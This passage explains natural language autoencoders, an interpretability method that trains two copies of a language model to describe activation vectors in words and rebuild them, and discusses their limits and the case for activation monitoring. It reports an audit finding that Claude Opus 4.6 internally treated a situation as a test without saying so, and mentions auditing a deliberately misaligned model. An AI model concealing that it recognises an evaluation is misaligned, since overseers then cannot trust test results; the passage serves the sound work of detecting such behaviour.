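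One tool for this work translates whole activation vectors into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the language model under study and trains them together. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The reward depends on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original.

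Researchers can use this tool without first deciding whether neurons or directions are the features. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although the model hadn't said so. In an automated test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those using the baseline methods.

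The descriptions can still be wrong. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful or readable explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check their audit findings. The model that writes the descriptions is also a very flexible readout. If it describes a user as a nurse, the original model may have represented the user's occupation, or the describing model may have inferred it from other details in the activations. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to know what influenced the original model's behaviour.

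Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.
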